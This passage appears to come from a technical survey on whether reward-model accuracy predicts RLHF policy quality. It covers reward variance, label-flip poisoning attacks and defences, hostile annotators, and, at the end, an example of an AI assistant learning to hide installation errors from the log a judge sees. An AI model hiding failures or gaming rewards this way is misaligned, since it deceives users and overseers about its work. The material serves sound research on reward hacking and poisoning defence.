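Elsewhere in this subject, Kendall's tau is used to evaluate a reward model by comparing two lists of scores for the same responses. In this table, it compares a list of accuracies with a list of outcomes, and so measures how well accuracy predicts policy quality. If no values tie, a tau of 0.656 means that the case with the higher accuracy had the better outcome in 83% of pairs. For PPO, the figure is 73%.

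The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. The score is 1 if that model gives the best policy, 1/2 if it gives the second best, and so on. An average of 0.517 is about what the developer would get by ending up with the second-best policy every time. Wen and colleagues also stress that outcomes varied widely among reward models of similar accuracy.

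They attribute the difference between the two methods to best-of-*n* optimisation being more local and stable. To test this, they repeated the PPO runs with KL penalties that hold the policy closer to its starting point. Tau rose to 0.549 at a penalty of 0.05 and was 0.493 at 0.1. But with no penalty, tau was 0.398 in this second experiment and 0.465 in the first, although the reward models were the same. If chance differences between runs can move tau by 0.07, the rise to 0.549 is only modest support for the explanation. The penalty also made the most accurate reward model a worse choice, with the mean reciprocal rank falling from 0.516 to 0.396.

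How well accuracy predicts policy performance also depends on how the reward models differ. Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the share of flipped labels. Accuracy then predicted best-of-*n* results much less well than when they varied model size, probably because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were all about equally accurate. When accuracies differ by only a point or two, other differences between reward models determine which policy is better.

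### Which test responses predict the outcome

A developer can also change the test. Wen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt instead of two, computed several measures of agreement with the stand-in, and correlated each measure with the normalised drop ratio.

| Measure of the reward model | Spearman correlation with outcome: best-of-*n* | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi, five responses | 0.677 | 0.688 |
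| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The top three rows are practically the same. Without ties, tau and accuracy rank reward models in the same order and should have identical correlations with the outcome. Ties were rare in this experiment, so the gaps of 0.009 and 0.015 between tau and accuracy mostly reflect how much the results vary with the sample of responses. Xi's lead over tau is no larger than these gaps.

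Xi also has a property that makes it risky as a grade for reward models. To compute it, sort the *N* responses by true reward, write down the rank *R* that the reward model gives to each, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |R_{i+1} - R_i|}{N^2 - 1}$$

A perfect ranking of five responses has four jumps of 1, so xi is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A reversed ranking also has four jumps of 1 and therefore the same xi. Xi detects whether one ranking depends on the other, but not in which direction, whereas tau is 1 for the perfect ranking and −1 for the reversed one.

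Calibration error compares the confidence implied by a reward model's score gaps, under the Bradley-Terry formula, with how often the model is right. It was nearly useless for predicting the policy's performance, since a reward model can be well calibrated and still rank responses poorly.

The benefit of using five responses was smaller than it appears in the table. For best-of-*n*, accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs had a correlation of 0.753, higher than any measure on the newly drawn responses. The larger sets did better only for PPO, with correlations of up to 0.688 against 0.610. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant and simulated annotators who make mistakes, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-*n* but gave no clear advantage for PPO.

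The quality of the test responses mattered more than which language model wrote them. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-*n*, accuracy predicted outcomes best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further, to where only good responses remain and the reward model has to tell them apart. This is plausible, but best-of-1,280 keeps only the highest-scoring of 1,280 responses, so one might have expected the top of the ranking to matter there too.

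Test prompts should resemble the prompts the policy will be used on, at least for best-of-*n*. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four kinds of prompt. Under PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to the others.

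Wen and colleagues also checked their best-of-*n* results against the prediction for independent normal noise, under which the true reward always rises with the learned reward. Several pairs of models lay far from the predicted curve, even though random label flips are about the mildest kind of error and should have suited the prediction. When the model trained on unflipped labels stood in for the true reward, its scores hardly fell as *n* grew. When the model with 15% of its labels flipped took that role, its scores declined under almost every other reward model, including some with similar accuracy. The same tau can therefore accompany either a harmless loss of efficiency or a decline in the true reward.

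### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough for policy-gradient training. Such training also needs the reward model to give clearly different scores to the responses that the policy actually produces. They measure this with the reward variance. For a policy π, a prompt *x* and a reward model *r*, it is

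$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them -1, 0 and 1, and another scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both models order the responses identically, so Kendall's tau between them is 1, but the reward variance is 0.67 under the first model and 0.0067 under the second. Reward variance also depends on how often the policy writes each response. If a policy writes only two responses, with scores 1 point apart, the variance is 0.25 when it writes each half the time and 0.0099 when it writes one of them 99% of the time.

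The simplest kind of policy shows why low variance slows training. Let the policy have one adjustable number θ for each response, with higher numbers making responses more likely. Gradient training on the average score *r̄* then changes the number for response *y* at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

A response gains ground if it scores above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often. The average score rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of these terms. No probability exceeds 1, so

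$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2 \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 \le \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2$$

The right-hand side is the reward variance. If it is very small, the learned reward can only increase slowly. The true reward also increases slowly, because the policy is hardly changing.

Razin and colleagues prove three theorems, all for training with exact gradients and very small steps.

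**Low variance means slow training.** The time needed to raise the expected value of any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the starting variance to the power -1/3. All else equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to any language model that writes one token at a time. The hard part of the proof is ruling out a slope that starts almost flat and quickly steepens. The researchers show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the slope cannot grow fast.

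Training with a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward more slowly. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that orders every pair of responses correctly but with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and another that orders almost every pair wrongly but with which training raises it quickly. The first model gives nearly identical scores, in the right order, to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. The second scores one excellent response far above the rest and reverses the order of the others, much like the reward with a tau of -0.96 among 100 outcomes that still led the optimiser to the best one. A more general version of the theorem covers nearly any two levels of accuracy.

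**The best reward model depends on the starting policy.** Suppose there are two excellent responses, and each of two reward models gives a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response but almost never the second learns quickly with the first reward model. With the second, nearly everything it writes gets the same score, so the reward variance is close to zero and it learns slowly. The second reward model works better for a policy that sometimes writes the second response but almost never the first.

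The last two theorems assume a simple policy with one number per response. Language models share parameters between responses, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of many others. Experiments were therefore needed to test whether the theorems' conclusions hold for these models.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that trains slowly

For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels. The training sets differed in how many prompts had responses from the starting policy and how many had stored responses from other language models. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing their order. The researchers put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

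| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed stand-in | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Stand-in itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained three times on each reward with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Training on the squeezed stand-in for the true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

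After one pass, the Pearson correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation with the gain was -0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and -0.51 for accuracy on stored responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. They point out that the negative correlations for accuracy reflect this choice and would not hold for every collection of reward models.

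The table also shows how a standard test set could mislead a developer. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on stored responses had the highest accuracy on stored responses and the lowest on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on responses by the model they were optimising. The reward models in their study all learned from the same prompts and responses and differed only in flipped labels, so a reward model that was accurate on one kind of response was probably accurate on the other.

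The paper limits its argument in two ways. First, accuracy still protects against reward hacking. In the longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the accurate reward models also reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy. Second, the theorem describes the early phase of training, and the advantage of an inaccurate reward model that trains the policy quickly is temporary.

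The argument also doesn't apply to best-of-*n* sampling, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Such a model correctly ranks any *n* responses the policy draws, so the response it scores highest is the one with the highest true reward.

Multiplying all the scores by ten raises their variance a hundredfold, but in preliminary experiments such rescaling did not change the results. Training estimates its gradient from a limited sample of responses, and when the real differences in score are small, the noise in that estimate can exceed them. Multiplying the scores enlarges both the differences and the noise.

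Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common training method, does a similar rescaling automatically. It draws several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 become 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41, and so do scores of 3, 0, 0 and -3. A reward model whose scores were all shrunk by the same factor would therefore train a policy just as the original would. But a group of equally good responses, separated only by small scoring errors, changes the policy as strongly as a group with real differences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) identifies this amplification of unreliable scores as a central cause of reward hacking and unstable training.

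### Moderately accurate reward models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies do best when trained with reward models of moderate accuracy. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points during its training, trained policies on these versions, and graded the policies with three independent reward models. On all three criteria and for all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a version of moderate accuracy.

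Their explanation is that the most accurate versions had overfitted, while the moderate ones gave rewards better suited to the task. For relevance and completeness, the best teacher's rewards varied more during training than the most accurate model's did, which at least loosely fits the idea of reward variance. For factuality they varied less, so the pattern does not cleanly confirm the theory.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. The most accurate reward models used for training had accuracies of 69% for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness, and the reward models that graded the policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. A grader that is barely more accurate than the model under test cannot reliably distinguish a policy that has improved from one that has learned to produce outputs the grader scores too highly. A policy might also score lower because it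 was trained with a reward model whose errors differ from the grader's.

Picking a single winner from many versions of a reward model also makes it likely that the most accurate version will not win. If twenty versions were equally good for training policies and chance decided which policy came first, the most accurate version would win only one time in twenty. The experiment covers a single dataset and one reward model design, as the paper acknowledges, and its policies are small. It shows that the most accurate version need not train the best policy, but it is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better in itself.

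### Errors that do no harm

Two reward models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which mistakes matter for policy-gradient training and find that some speed it up.

One of their examples has a single best response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and many bad ones with -1. Suppose the starting policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so its average reward is -0.80. By the rule above, θ grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the best one, so the policy quickly shifts towards the mediocre response. Once that response dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8. Training then stalls because the best response exceeds the average by only 0.2 and the policy hardly ever writes it.

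If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response -1, the average is -0.98, the best response gains at a rate of 0.02, and the mediocre one declines slightly. The policy then moves directly toward the best response. This error lowers both accuracy and tau, but Shang and colleagues prove that the time it saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

Other errors make almost no difference. A response that scores below the policy's average becomes less likely whether its score is slightly or very wrong. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect within a limited training time, because the rule multiplies every gap by the response's probability. This holds only while the response stays rare. The spinning robot arm shows what can happen when an optimiser reaches behaviour that was absent at the start.

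Harmful reward model errors include giving a bad response the highest score, which encourages reward hacking, and giving a common bad response a middling score, which can keep the policy near that response for a long time.

Under GRPO, a misordered pair does more harm when the error moves a translation across the group's average score. This corrects a claim in *GRRM* (2026), a study of reward models for machine translation, that any misordered pair misleads the policy because training depends on the ranking within each group. Suppose four translations have true scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a reward model swaps the scores of the last two. Both still fall below the group's average of 2, so training makes both less likely, though by the wrong relative amounts. Swapping the second and third would be worse, because training would make the third translation more likely when it should become less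 likely.

Shang and colleagues applied the idea by defining a harm-aware version of accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair if the worse response still scores below the average that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. They then trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 publicly available reward models, three times each, using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts.

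### Judges that write out their reasoning

Some reward models are language models that read two responses and write down which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on creative writing. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, stood in for human voters. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Its labels were used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the judges gave only a verdict, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first.

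The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). At each step, the policy generated two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The stand-in then compared stories from different policies, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed better with the stand-in on stored pairs of stories. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead at the peak of training was 126 Elo points, or an expected win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. In five of the eight, the lead exceeded the statistical uncertainty that the researchers could measure, which did not include differences between training runs.

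The same reversal appeared during the training of a single reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 steps, but the checkpoint from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final one. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding, but with larger models and a stand-in much larger than the judge.

Low reward variance cannot explain these results, because DPO receives only the judge's choice, not a score. The reasoning judges probably made more mistakes on the stories that the policy came to write, although Raychev and colleagues could not measure this directly. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

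The stand-in may also have favoured the verdict-only side, because it was a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges, Qwen3, and may have shared their preferences. When a different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, the verdict-only side won 42, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one setting, when the rating of the policy with a verdict-only judge peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The stand-in rated these stories highly, but someone who read several of them might not have.

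### The optimiser, the length of training and the starting policy

These studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in label noise, so accuracy reflected most of the differences between them and predicted outcomes reasonably well. Shang and colleagues compared models from different developers, which also differed in training data, size and the spread of their scores. Accuracy was only one of many influences on outcomes in that comparison, and the correlation was weak. Three other conditions affect how much a given difference in accuracy matters.

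Which features of a reward model matter depends on the optimiser. Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the responses it draws, and these always come from the unchanged starting policy. A test on such responses therefore covers nearly everything that matters, provided it includes enough of the highest-scoring ones. Policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between scores, and it changes the responses the reward model has to score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference with *RewardBench 2*, a more difficult public test. Accuracy on the test correlated strongly with best-of-*n* results but was only a helpful signal for PPO.

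The length of training can change which of two reward models appears better. Suppose a policy trained with the first gains 1 point of learned reward per pass through the prompts, and half of that gain is true reward until the true reward peaks after three passes. A policy trained with the second gains only 0.3 points per pass, but all of it is true reward. After two passes, the first policy has gained 1 point of true reward and the second 0.6. After ten passes, the second has gained 3 points and the first at most 1.5. A study that stopped after two passes would therefore favor the less accurate reward model.

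With longer training, the more accurate judge does not always produce the better policy. Raychev and colleagues compared a trained reasoning judge, about 83% accurate, with the same language model before that training, which was 60% accurate. The policy optimised against the trained judge peaked at 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy optimised against the untrained judge stood at 542. The trained judge's 83% accuracy was on stories written by people, and it did not predict how the judge would perform after hundreds of steps of optimisation against it.

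The starting policy matters because it determines which responses the reward model must tell apart. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models, even if the reward model scores well on the test.

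A stronger starting policy may also find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with the same reasoning judge. Those with up to 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

Even a reward based on exact rules can suit one policy and not another. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two written constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. Giving half credit for meeting one constraint worked well when the starting policy met the two constraints about equally often. When one constraint was much easier, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, whereas rewarding only fully correct answers could teach both. The rules and the measure of success were the same in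 each case, and whether partial credit helped or hurt depended only on how the policy behaved before training.

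## Experiments with manipulated feedback

When labels contain only random errors, a reward model that ranks behaviour more accurately usually trains a better policy. Manipulation weakens this relation because it can place errors on the behaviour that an optimiser will favour. Experiments with false labels, misled judges and altered reward signals show how this happens, although most measure only the ranking or only the policy.

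### Random and targeted flips

Suppose an honest judge prefers one response to another with probability *p*, and someone then flips 20% of all labels at random. The response now wins with probability

$$0.8p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

This still increases with *p*, so the flips preserve the order of the preference probabilities, and a learner can recover that order with enough comparisons.

The flips do lower test scores. If a reward model orders 90% of clean pairs correctly, its expected accuracy on the flipped labels is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. In general, if a share ε of the labels is flipped and no pairs tie,

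$$\tau_{\text{flipped}} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\tau_{\text{clean}}$$

so tau falls from 0.8 to 0.48. Even a perfect reward model would score only 80% on these labels. But every model's tau shrinks by the same factor, so on a large test set the most accurate model still comes first.

Suppose someone flips only the comparisons that involve one bad behaviour, which make up 2% of the pairs among 100 behaviours. A reward model that scores 100% on the manipulated labels ranks the bad behaviour first and the rest correctly, as in the 100-outcome example. A model that ranks every behaviour correctly would score 98% on those labels. The first model's clean tau is still 0.96, but the policy chooses the bad behaviour.

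Testing both reward models on clean labels would not have helped a developer choose between them. The model trained on targeted flips has the higher clean tau, 0.96 compared with 0.8 for the model trained on random flips, but optimising it produces the worst possible policy. If the errors of the model trained on random flips behave like independent normal noise, about 90% of the apparent gain from optimising that model is real.

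Random flips can still do harm because they compress the scores. After the flips, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so the fitted gap between two responses cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. A true gap of 3 points shrinks to 1.2, which can change the risks a policy takes after policy-gradient training.

### Swapped labels and the selection of responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how swapped labels affect a reward model's accuracy and how well the model then selects responses. The study builds on choice blindness, a finding from psychology that people often fail to notice when someone replaces their choice with the option they rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of these pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as the worker's choice and asked the worker to justify it. The workers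 noticed only 9% of the swaps.

This result suggests that annotators would rarely catch a faulty or compromised labelling system. It does not show that ordinary labels are false, because ordinary labelling systems do not swap people's answers.

Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 161,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, after swapping up to half of the labels at random. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels. When 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the training labels were swapped, the smaller model's test accuracy fell by 0.9, 2.5, 4.5 and 17.4 percentage points. Swapping half of the labels at random leaves no information in them, and accuracy at that level was no better than chance.

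The small early losses in accuracy understate how much the reward model's judgments changed, because accuracy reflects only the difference between the share of pairs that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model disagreed with the clean-label model on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% swapped, these shares were about 12% and 8%.

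If there are no ties, the share of changed choices also gives tau between each reward model and the clean-label model. Tau is about 0.77 with 10% of labels swapped, 0.59 with 30% and 0.13 with 50%. These values matter because Wu used the clean-label model as a stand-in for the true reward in the selection test.

In that test, a language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of up to 64. The clean-label model's selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and was about zero when half were swapped. But every reward model, including the one trained on uninformative labels, gave its own selections higher scores as the sample grew.

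Ranking agreement and selection quality therefore declined together under random swaps. At 50% corruption, selection failed completely, but accuracy had also fallen to chance, so an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. Wu concludes, more alarmingly, that selection fails at levels of corruption that standard accuracy cannot detect. That may be true of the partial losses at 10% or 20%, but not of the complete failure at 50%.

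Using the clean-label model as the grader also makes mild corruption look worse than it is. That model in effect graded its own choices, so no other model could beat it. Two reward models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, and this test would count those disagreements as errors. Measured against the human labels, the reward model with 10% of its training labels swapped was almost as good as the clean-label model.

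The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank faster than accuracy did. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for the larger one at 33%. By the formula for random flips, swapping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies small gaps by 1 − 2ε, so they should halve at 25%, between the two observed figures. Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, so smaller gaps alone cannot explain the loss in selection quality.

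The reward model trained on uninformative labels still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and response length. A policy optimised against it would probably learn to write longer answers, even though the labels did not favour them.

### Which comparisons are false

The effect of false labels depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Suppose a reward model scores each behaviour as its true quality times a single weight *w*. Training starts at *w* = 0, where each correct label raises *w* and each flipped label lowers it, in proportion to the quality gap between the two behaviours. The fitted weight is positive, and the order correct, only if the total gap is larger for correctly labelled pairs than for flipped ones.

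Random flips reverse the order when more than half of the labels are false. If the flips all fall on the clearest pairs and the gaps are normally distributed, the order reverses when about 24% of the labels are false, because those pairs account for half of the total gap.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of error on three simulated robots. A program labeled pairs of short clips by their true reward, then flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest differences. The researchers trained policies on the learned rewards and divided each policy's true return by that of a policy trained on the true reward. The table shows the averages over ten runs. The second column comes from applying the normal model to the share of flipped pairs.

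| Clearest pairs flipped | Their share of the total gap | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 18% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 12.5% | 31% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 52% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Policies in HalfCheetah and Ant kept most of their performance with 12.5% of labels flipped and lost nearly all of it at 25%, roughly where the one-weight model predicts a reversal. The match may be partly luck, since the reward models were small neural networks and the real gaps may not be normally distributed. Policies in Hopper performed badly at every flip rate, so those results provide little evidence about the threshold.

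Other kinds of error lowered HalfCheetah performance by less. The policy reached 0.69 when the simulated judge gave most weight to the end of each clip. It reached 0.79 at the highest noise level when the judge was often wrong on close pairs but rarely on clear ones.

Bukharin and colleagues also propose a remedy, R³M, which gives each comparison its own correction term and penalises large corrections. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a label's influence on the reward model is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to it. A label favouring a response that the model scores 3 points lower has an influence of 0.95, while a label on an evenly matched pair has an influence of 0.5. The correction terms cap this influence at a fixed level λ. If λ is 0.1, both labels have an influence of 0.1, so an obviously false label affects the model no more than a label on a close pair.

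The cap helped in nearly every setting, but policies still performed poorly when many labels were false and these were concentrated on clear pairs. With 25% of labels flipped, the cap raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.09 to 0.21 and Ant's from 0.21 to 0.26. The researchers tuned each method using the policy's true return, which a developer facing manipulated feedback could not do. They reported policy performance but not how well the learned rewards ranked clean pairs.

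*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) extends the same idea to policies that score a response as a weighted sum of many features. It studies DPO, which in its offline form trains the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. Flipping a comparison shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two responses' features, which in the one-weight model is the quality gap.

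A defender can therefore calculate in advance which flips would do the most damage, without knowing which labels are false. The proposed defence removes the *K* pairs with the largest potential shift, where *K* is an upper limit on the number of flips. Setting *K* too high also harms the policy, because it removes more clean pairs.

The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, and gave it the exact number of flips. They measured the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and each policy trained on manipulated ones. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest potential shift, removing those pairs cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence was much less effective against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy. It reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when combined with a penalty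 on large changes to the policy.

This experiment measured neither clean ranking agreement nor true reward. A policy can differ from the clean policy without being worse, and the average divergence can be low even when an attack does serious harm on a few prompts. If an attack changed the policy on only 1% of prompts, with a divergence of 3 on each, the average would be 0.03, less than a fifth of the undefended figure.

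Wu also compared targeted swaps, and the result contradicts the one-weight model. Swapping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the smaller reward model's choices on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed its choices on only 23%. Under the normal model, the closest 30% of pairs account for 7% of the total gap, so swapping them should have had little effect.

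Wu's argument that close pairs supply most of the learning signal does not explain the result. It holds for correct labels, because a model learns little from a pair it already orders confidently, but a false label on a clear pair changes the model most. The two experiments differ in their tasks, the size of their reward models and probably how they measured the gaps, and neither tests which difference is responsible. A developer should therefore not assume that errors on close pairs are harmless.

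### An expert who is consistently wrong

Feedback often comes from several people, and one of them may answer falsely on purpose. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulated four experts who compared a robot's trajectories. Three preferred the better trajectory but occasionally erred on close pairs. The fourth answered at random in one version of the experiment and favoured the worse trajectory in the other. Each expert judged a separate set of pairs, so a majority vote on individual pairs was impossible.

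Their method, TTP, learns a trust value α for each expert together with a shared reward. The probability that expert *k* prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

α becomes positive for an expert whose answers agree with the reward being learned, stays near zero for one who answers at random, and becomes negative for one who is consistently wrong. A negative α reverses the expert's answers, so even false labels help in learning the reward.

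On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the policy trained with TTP succeeded about 85% of the time despite the hostile expert, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which treats all experts as equally reliable, had a success rate near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half of TTP's success rate. When the fourth expert answered at random, every method learned the task to some extent. On a running task with the hostile expert, TTP reached a return of about 800, compared with 570 for the best alternative.

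PEBBLE's failure is surprising because the hostile expert did not destroy the order of preferences. If the pairs reach the experts at random, then for a learner that ignores who answered, the labels are in effect flipped at random 25% of the time. A trajectory that reliable experts prefer with probability *p* wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p* with the hostile expert and 0.125 + 0.75*p* with the random expert. Both probabilities rise with *p*, but the difference between good and bad trajectories is only two thirds as large with the hostile expert as with the random one.

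Evidently, a ranking that manipulated feedback preserves on average can still be lost when comparisons are limited. Training can make this worse, because an early error in the reward changes which trajectories the policy produces and so which pairs the experts see next. Tien and colleagues likewise found that a small share of wrong labels left test accuracy high but damaged the policy.

Knowing who gave each answer can make a hostile expert, who consistently lies, more useful than one who answers at random. Hosseini and colleagues used a walking task with five experts. Two were reliable, two were random, and the fifth was either hostile or random. After 500 comparisons, the average return was 533 when the fifth was hostile and 263 when the fifth was random. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

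TTP works only if reliable experts outnumber hostile ones. Reversing both the reward and every trust value leaves all predicted answers unchanged, so the correct version cannot be identified from the comparisons alone. TTP starts by trusting everyone equally, so it follows the majority. In separate tests without a policy, it learned a reward that correlated with the true one in 100% of runs with three reliable experts and one hostile one, and in 0% of runs with one reliable expert and three hostile ones.

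Those separate tests measured agreement with the true reward, but the robot experiments measured only success and return. The study therefore cannot show whether PEBBLE's policies failed because the learned rewards had a low tau, or failed even though those rewards ranked stored trajectories well, as happened with the spinning Reacher arm.

A single trust value per expert would also miss an attacker who lies selectively. An expert who answers honestly on 98% of pairs and lies about one behaviour agrees with the majority almost all the time, so TTP would give that expert positive trust. When the simulated hostile expert lied only some of the time, TTP stopped reversing the expert's answers and gave them little weight. Hosseini and colleagues warn that consistent disagreement may reflect different values, in which case reversing someone's answers would override a legitimate minority view.

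### Judges who see only part of what happened

Honest judges can also give misleading feedback if they cannot see everything the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, so a judge who sees no error must guess whether the installation worked.

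Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth -2, because the user discovers it later. When the log shows no error, the judge assigns probability 0.9 to success. The judge therefore values every clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-2) = 8.8. A reward model trained on this judge's comparisons learns to score a hidden failure at 8.8 and a visible failure at 0, so a policy that cannot complete the installation learns to hide the error.

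The same judge can also reward unnecessary effort. A real success with a clean log is worth 10, but the judge gives it only 8.8 because the log doesn't prove the success. If the assistant prints a long log that does prove it, the extra reading time lowers the true value to 9, while the judge's estimate rises to 9. The policy therefore learns to print the long log.

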